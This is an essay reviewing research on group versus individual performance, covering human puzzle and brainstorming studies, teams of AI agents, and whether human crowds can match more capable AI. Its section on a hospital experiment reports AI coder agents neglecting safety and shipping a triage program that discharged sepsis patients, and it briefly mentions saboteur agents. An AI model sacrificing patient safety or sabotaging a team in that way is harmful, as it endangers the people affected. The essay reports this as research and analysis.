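In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues had people crack a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, the solvers wrote an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, and tested a guess about the code. A clever equation can identify more than one letter at once. If the letters stand for 0 to 9, for example, adding all ten gives 45, so the answer "DG" means that D is 4 and G is 5.

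Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials to solve the puzzles than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs did only as well as two people working separately, according to Scientific American. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on similar puzzles. These puzzles probably suit groups because members can use arithmetic to prove a good idea to the others, and can catch each other's mistakes.

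However, groups of five did no better than groups of three. Laughlin's team also counted trials, not hours of work. A group that needed fewer trials would save money if each one were an expensive laboratory test, but if trials were free, it might be cheaper to pay one person to make a few more.

People who brainstorm together generally produce fewer ideas, and less creative ones, than the same number of people working apart. One reason is that only one person can talk at a time. In an hour's meeting of six people, each gets about ten minutes to speak and spends the other fifty listening, which interrupts their own thinking. People also hold back ideas that might look foolish, or leave the effort to others. In an online forum, everyone can type at once, so no one has to wait for a turn.

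Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) tested whether the balance changes as a single task, the room-assignment puzzle, gets harder. Watts, one of the researchers, explains that they could make the puzzle more complex without changing anything else by adding students, rooms and rules about who could go where. They compared groups of three, who could communicate only by typed messages, with sets of three people working separately.

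The groups were more efficient (they scored more points for the time they took) only on complex puzzles, and even there they didn't find better solutions than the best of the three people working separately. On this basis, MIT Sloan advises managers who want a workable answer quickly to give complex problems to a group and simple ones to people working independently. A manager who cares more about quality than speed might do just as well to let three people try separately and keep the best result.

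The advantage on complex puzzles may depend on how people communicate. *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of puzzle with groups of three on video calls and found the opposite pattern. On easy puzzles, groups got 100% of the possible points and individuals got 94%. On hard puzzles, groups got 90% and individuals got 94%. One member of each group shared a screen, so the others may have put in less effort, though the researchers didn't measure this. The evidence is weak because the 21 people who solved hard puzzles together made up only seven groups, and the difference on hard puzzles narrowly missed statistical significance even when the analysis counted them as 21 separate people.

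### Are some groups just smarter?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed that groups have a similar factor. They had 192 groups of two to five people work on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and this factor was not strongly related to the members' average or highest intelligence.

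Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson disputed this in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017) after reanalysing the data. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argues that group performance depends on several things, including leadership, communication and decision-making, which no single factor can capture. Woolley, Kim and Malone defended the original claim in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). Across three meta-analyses, the average IQ of a group's members correlated modestly with its performance, at about 0.28.

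The dispute matters much more to someone choosing between two groups than to someone choosing between a group and an expert, because a collective intelligence score only ranks groups against each other. Even the top-ranked group could do worse than its own best member.

### Which tasks suit a team of AI agents

Teams of AI agents might avoid most of these losses, since agents don't get bored or shy. The largest controlled test, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers together. The others had a leader, a debate among equals, or both. The single agents and the teams had the same total computing budget, so a team couldn't win just by using more computation.

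| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, from worst to best kind |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work with many software tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line computing tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

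The changes are relative, so +81% in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Teams made almost no difference overall (−0.3% on average).

The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and a leader then combined their findings. In the game, making a wall meant looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft, although only the crafting was necessary. The first two agents used computing budget that the third could have used for thinking.

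Teams also tended to help less once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task, because there was less left to gain. This was the most reliable pattern in the data. It suggests that stronger models will benefit less from teamwork on the same tasks, although people will presumably give them harder ones. The exact threshold is uncertain because it comes from six sets of tasks, two of which had only 20 problems each.

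Agents that exchanged messages needed more turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with a leader took 27.7, and a team with both a leader and debate took 44.3. Kim and colleagues estimate that doubling the size of a team more than triples the number of turns. But teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors, while teams whose agents worked separately made slightly more.

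Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications. Text processed per agent was lowest with around eight agents. The total, which is what a customer pays for, kept rising as agents joined, so the low per-agent figure doesn't make eight the best size. Their own design, which routed most communication through a coordinator, used about as much text as rival designs but took longer to finish.

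### Is one agent enough?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should usually win if both sides get the same amount of thinking. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent has in front of it, and $M$ the messages that a team writes from the same material. Then

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out a clue, but it can't add one that wasn't in the original.

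They tested this on questions that require several facts in a row. With 500 tokens (word fragments) of thinking, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%. The teams did better only with the smallest budget, 100 tokens, which was too little for either to reason usefully.

The inequality assumes that the agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given. Real models miss details in long texts, so a team that filters the material first can do better. The argument also doesn't apply when team members start with different information, as people in a crowd nearly always do.

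Very long tasks are another exception. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reviews both sides of this debate and describes a system that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. No lone agent came close to doing this. It is a weakest-member task, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would produce about 100 errors over a million steps. Short steps at least make each result easy to check before the next one depends on it.

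### Agents that compromise too much

AI teams also have trouble using their best member's expertise. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the experts' reasoning for the Moon Survival exercise and told its teammates that it was the expert, but the teammates still bargained with it. In one discussion, the expert explained why a portable heater was nearly useless, and a teammate proposed ranking it eighth as a compromise. Human groups generally defer to the expert once they know who it is.

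This got worse as teams grew from two agents to four to eight, because each new member further diluted the expert's opinion. But compromise also meant that a saboteur on the team did little damage. These experiments used small, older models, so newer ones may defer to experts more readily.

On academic test questions, the teams' losses were smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. Those figures, a shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1%, compare the teams with one that always picks whichever member is right. Compared with the best single model, the teams were half a point to two points behind on four of the five tests and 10.5 points behind on the fifth. When the researchers told the teams which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four tests. But nobody using such a team would have that information, because the researchers worked it out from the correct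 answers.

### When safety is nobody's job

People in a crowd are less likely to help a stranger when they assume someone else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found something like it in AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

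The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 had sepsis. The test therefore measured which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Programs made by teams of AI agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs made by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 or less with the two weakest. More capable models don't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest, at 3 points, on a second task, which was to recommend news without spreading misinformation.

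The manager had given each coder one part of the program. The coders often didn't test the whole program, so they didn't see that it sent sick patients home. Those who did see the problem were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task. The 84% calls for some caution because another Claude model judged these behaviours from the transcripts and knew how each run had turned out.

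Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

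### What AI teams can avoid

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares AI teams to networks of ordinary computers. Both wait for their slowest member, make conflicting changes and spend effort on messages. Faster agents will shorten the waits, but somebody still has to divide the work sensibly and check that the parts fit together.

AI teams lose much less time when a new member joins. A latecomer to Polymath1 had hundreds of comments to read, while an agent can read that many in minutes, and a copy of an agent can start with everything the original had in its context. This makes it easy to add agents halfway through a job or replace one that fails. But a copy will probably inherit the original's misunderstandings, so it is a poor choice for checking the original's work.

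Teams of agents also avoid most losses from poor motivation. Agents don't tire, worry about tenure or leave a forum after weeks of insults, as Krush did. Yet the coders in the sepsis experiment neglected safety even though they did the jobs they had been given, and people could make the same mistake under the same instructions.

The biggest difference may be that AI doesn't need a team to get more work done. One person can't work ten people's hours, so a human project that needs those hours has to accept the coordination losses. An AI company can give the whole budget to one agent when a task doesn't split well, and use a team when it does. Anthropic and Axiom Math used dozens of agents on their very large proofs because the work came in parts and Lean could check each one.

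## Whether pooled human effort could match more capable AI

The main way people can put more thought into a problem at once is to add more people, which brings coordination losses because they can't merge into one bigger mind. Writers on advanced AI disagree about how much adding people can achieve.

### Do many ordinary minds add up to a better one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks adding minds increases problem-solving power less than making them bigger or faster, which in turn helps less than designing them better. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) summarizes this as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". No number of chimpanzees, for example, could match a human's intellectual output. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but several slow processors can't always replace a fast one,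 because some steps have to wait for others.

Yudkowsky's main example with people is Kasparov's 1999 game against the World. The 5,000 or so voters on a typical move together had roughly $10^{18}$ synapses (connections between brain cells), while Kasparov had about $10^{14}$, but he still won. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the voters couldn't copy the best player's skill into everyone else's head, so they had to persuade each other in words.

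The synapse count exaggerates how much of the crowd was working on the game. Ten to twenty regular analysts did most of the analysis, so the World's advantage in brains was closer to 20 to 1 than to 5,000 to 1. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection, replying that such waste is typical of human attempts to scale up, which seems fair. But the waste doesn't show that twenty good analysts can achieve little together, and they kept the game theoretically drawn until move 54. Kasparov also had assistants and chess programs. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that Kasparov had been reading the World's forum, which "weakens the degree of evidence substantially".

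He also argues that adding more scientists speeds up science very little. By his estimate, progress was no faster from 1970 to 2010 than in the previous forty years, despite far more researchers, though he admits to knowing most fields only from a distance. AIs might avoid this problem if the cause is bureaucracy wasting scientists' efforts, but they will face the same difficulty if the easy discoveries are gone. In *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion, a physicist working on graphene (a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon) recalled publishing a simple experiment, after which each new one had to be much more complicated.

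In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could greatly exceed human ability. The three pose different problems for a crowd.

| Form of superintelligence | What it can do | What a crowd would need to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | What a human mind can do, but much faster | A task that splits into parts |
| Collective | Far more than existing groups, by combining many smaller intellects | More people or better organisation |
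| Quality | Intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice | Something other than numbers, such as information the AI lacks |

Suppose an AI thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person. A thousand people could transcribe an archive as quickly as the AI. But if a proof takes 1,000 steps, and each step takes a person an hour and depends on the result of the previous one, the AI finishes in an hour while the thousand people still need 1,000 hours.

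The chimpanzee comparison applies only to quality, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't fit it neatly. AI found arguments that mathematicians had missed for decades, but people can still follow and check many of them, whereas a chimpanzee can't check algebra. So people can fall far behind AI at finding solutions and still be able to judge them.

### The argument from societies

Robin Hanson, the economist who designed the automated market maker, debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. In essays published with the transcript of the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson argues that most valuable innovation comes from many small improvements by many people. He argues that humans overtook chimpanzees mainly because language let them accumulate and share insights, and that farming and industry then sped up growth mainly by spreading innovations faster.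 He therefore saw less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky saw more than a 10% chance.

Later writers have developed the idea that people do much of their thinking collectively. Muthukrishna and Henrich, in *Innovation in the Collective Brain*, argue that innovation emerges from people learning from each other, not from a talented few. The science writer Matt Ridley cites Leonard Read's essay "I, Pencil", which points out that no single person knows how to make even a pencil. Ridley also notes that Pacific islands with larger connected populations had more technology. Better technology can also support more people, which weakens this evidence.

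We can't tell from human history how much of our success came from our brains and how much from sharing knowledge, because humans had both. Yudkowsky considers the argument that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly between them. That seems right, but a human raised without anyone else's knowledge wouldn't get far with linear algebra either.

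A bigger problem with using Hanson's argument to defend human crowds is that he expected superintelligent machines and doubted only that one project would outrun all the others. A society of specialised AIs that trade with each other would fit his premises just as well. Developers have also trained language models on vast amounts of human writing, so the models start with much of the accumulated knowledge that Hanson considered decisive. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which looks back at the debate, adds that sharing learned content between neural networks turned out to be fairly easy.

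So people could lose their advantage even if Hanson is right about where capability comes from. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he could change his mind about intelligence if he saw examples of big, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system.

### An AI can have copies

Even if one AI couldn't match a society, its owner could run many copies of it. Ten thousand volunteers who each give an hour a week contribute 10,000 hours of work. Sixty copies of an AI that works at human speed, day and night, contribute 10,080 hours in the same week. If the AI works ten times as fast, six copies can do the same amount of work.

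Computing power limits how many copies of an AI can run. Copies also share most of their errors, so sixty of them provide sixty times the labour but far fewer than sixty independent opinions. People are therefore more likely to contribute by being different from the AI than by outnumbering it.

Whether people can contribute enough to match more capable AI depends on which AI they face and what tools they have. They might compete without AI tools against an AI, use AI tools against an AI working alone, or use weaker AI against stronger AI. A result in one contest is weak evidence about the others.

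### People alone against AI

People working without AI have already lost to it at chess, and the best human forecasters are roughly level with the best AI systems even when they can use AI for research. Medicine is less settled. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a test in which Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and doctors with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

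MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and check them. The human doctors in the study had no such panel. TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult (reported in Park, 2026). The study is strong evidence that the system beats a generalist on these cases, but it doesn't show how a panel of human doctors would have done.

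Pooling could help the doctors in principle. If ten of them each had a 36% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, at least one would be right 99% of the time. Real doctors would do worse than that because a case that baffles one tends to baffle the others. They would also have to recognise which of them was right, and a diagnosis is much harder to check than a proof. (The test was also only a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what would happen to patients.)

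### People with AI against AI alone

People often override an AI when it is right, even though they could match its performance by always accepting its answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

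The results behind this average differed widely by type of task. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options, but did better by 0.19 on creation tasks, such as producing text or images. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts.

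It mattered even more which side was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment used the same AI accuracy and the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
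| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who know birds can probably tell when an AI has misidentified one, but people who can't spot a fake hotel review are also bad at judging when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision, and neither explanations nor confidence ratings from the AI made a clear difference to performance. This counts against crowds, because as AI becomes more capable, there will be more tasks on which people are bad at judging when to overrule it.

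Most of these experiments used older AI, but the pattern has persisted with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October 2026 update by the same group, people with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI on its own, so the rest could show that AI helps people but not whether adding people improves on AI alone.

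One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which the model GPT-4o answered 71% of questions correctly by itself and people working with it did better. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one would leave people less to correct.

The most encouraging result for mixed groups comes from a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues. They simulated groups by combining over 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and five AI models made for more than 2,100 written cases, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups of AI models beat 85% of the individual professionals. Groups of both people and models did best, because the two made different errors and people often knew the answer when the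 AI failed.

This is consistent with the meta-analysis. In most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person saw the AI's suggestion and decided whether to trust it. Zöller and colleagues instead used a rule to combine separate diagnoses, so nobody had to make that judgement. This also kept people from copying the AI, which preserved the independence that made them useful. But the cases were short texts, and the models were far weaker than those of late 2026. Microsoft's figures don't show whether adding doctors' opinions to MAI-DxO's would still have helped.

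### How much a crowd can add as AI improves

If the AI's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_A$, the crowd's have $\sigma_C$ and the two are unrelated, the most accurate average gives the crowd this weight:

$$w=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_C^2}$$

We can pair better and better AIs with the very large crowd from the earlier example, whose average had a standard deviation of 11.

| AI's error | Error of a simple average | Error with the best weights | Best weight on the crowd | Crowd stops helping if errors correlate above |
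|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 35% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 12% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.97 | 3% | 0.18 |

With the weakest AI, a simple average of the AI's and the crowd's estimates is more accurate than either alone. With the strongest, a simple average nearly triples the AI's error, and the best possible weighting reduces it by less than 2%. The last column is $\sigma_A/\sigma_C$. This ratio falls as the AI improves, so the crowd's errors must be less correlated with the AI's before the crowd's estimate deserves any weight.

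Human and AI errors may well be too similar for combining their judgments to help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that scientists and AI systems often rely on the same literature and datasets. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how errors must correlate for a combination to help, and reports that current models don't naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors had little effect.

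People can also misjudge how much an AI's opinion overlaps with their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own.

### People with weaker AI against stronger AI

Whether people using a weaker AI could match a stronger AI working alone would matter if a few companies kept their best models to themselves, or if people used an older AI they trusted to check a newer one they didn't. There is much less evidence on this question. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* also tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39% alone but still helped people improve. A direct test would compare people using Llama against GPT-4o working alone.

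Whether pooled human effort could match a more capable AI probably depends on how easily people can check the AI's work. With the proof checker Lean, people with modest tools can safely use a proof they could never have found.

Small gaps matter much more in security, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. If a crowd with an older AI finds 95 of a program's 100 flaws, an attacker with a newer AI can still succeed by finding one of the other five. Adding people to the crowd would help only if they searched in ways the older AI didn't.

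### Knowledge that the AI doesn't have

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made a case for dispersed decision-making that doesn't depend on anyone being clever. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty, and that no central planner has all of it. Prices let people act on this knowledge anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why.

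Hayek's argument seems to give people a lasting role even beside a very capable AI, because a brilliant planner can't fill the half-empty ship without knowing about it. But AI agents now read their users' messages and schedules and act for them. If the shipping company's agent has information about the empty space, it can offer that space to other companies' agents in seconds, without anyone at the company doing anything.

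Agents will have more trouble with facts that nobody has recorded, such as an engineer's sense that a machine sounds wrong. Sensors may capture some of these. Facts that people want to hide, such as a salesperson's expectation of a bad quarter, are harder to collect. Making agents more intelligent doesn't remove people's reason to keep quiet, but a market like Hewlett-Packard's at least paid them for what they knew. Rival companies also won't want their agents to share everything.

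Hayek's argument for keeping decisions dispersed still holds fairly well, but it doesn't show that people should do the thinking. AI agents could hold the local knowledge, trade on it and respond to prices. People would then mainly supply facts, and AI would do most of the work of combining them.

### Being right and having the right to decide

The comparisons so far have involved questions with correct answers. The ox at Plymouth had a definite weight, so a perfect scale would have made the crowd's guesses unnecessary. When a town votes on whether to turn a car park into a playground, the residents are deciding what they want, not estimating a correct answer. An AI may forecast the traffic, the cost and even the result of the vote better than any resident, but the decision binds the residents partly because they had a say in it.

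Replacing a vote with an accurate prediction of its outcome would take away voters' say in the decision, along with their chance to hear an argument and change their minds, or to surprise the people who made the prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing human-AI teams with people working alone still makes sense where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons. In such cases, how well the AI performs alone isn't the only thing that matters.

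Many real decisions mix the two kinds of question. In the sepsis experiment, the agents had to catch nearly all the cases on a budget too small to allow it. A better AI could predict more accurately how many patients each extra thousand dollars would save, but it couldn't learn from the data how much the hospital ought to spend. Somebody answerable to the patients and to whoever pays has to decide that.

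Organisers can also learn something from a vote that fails completely as an estimate. In 1999 the World team voted to give away its queen in protest. The move was absurd as chess, but a stronger chess program could not have helped the players decide whether to protest.
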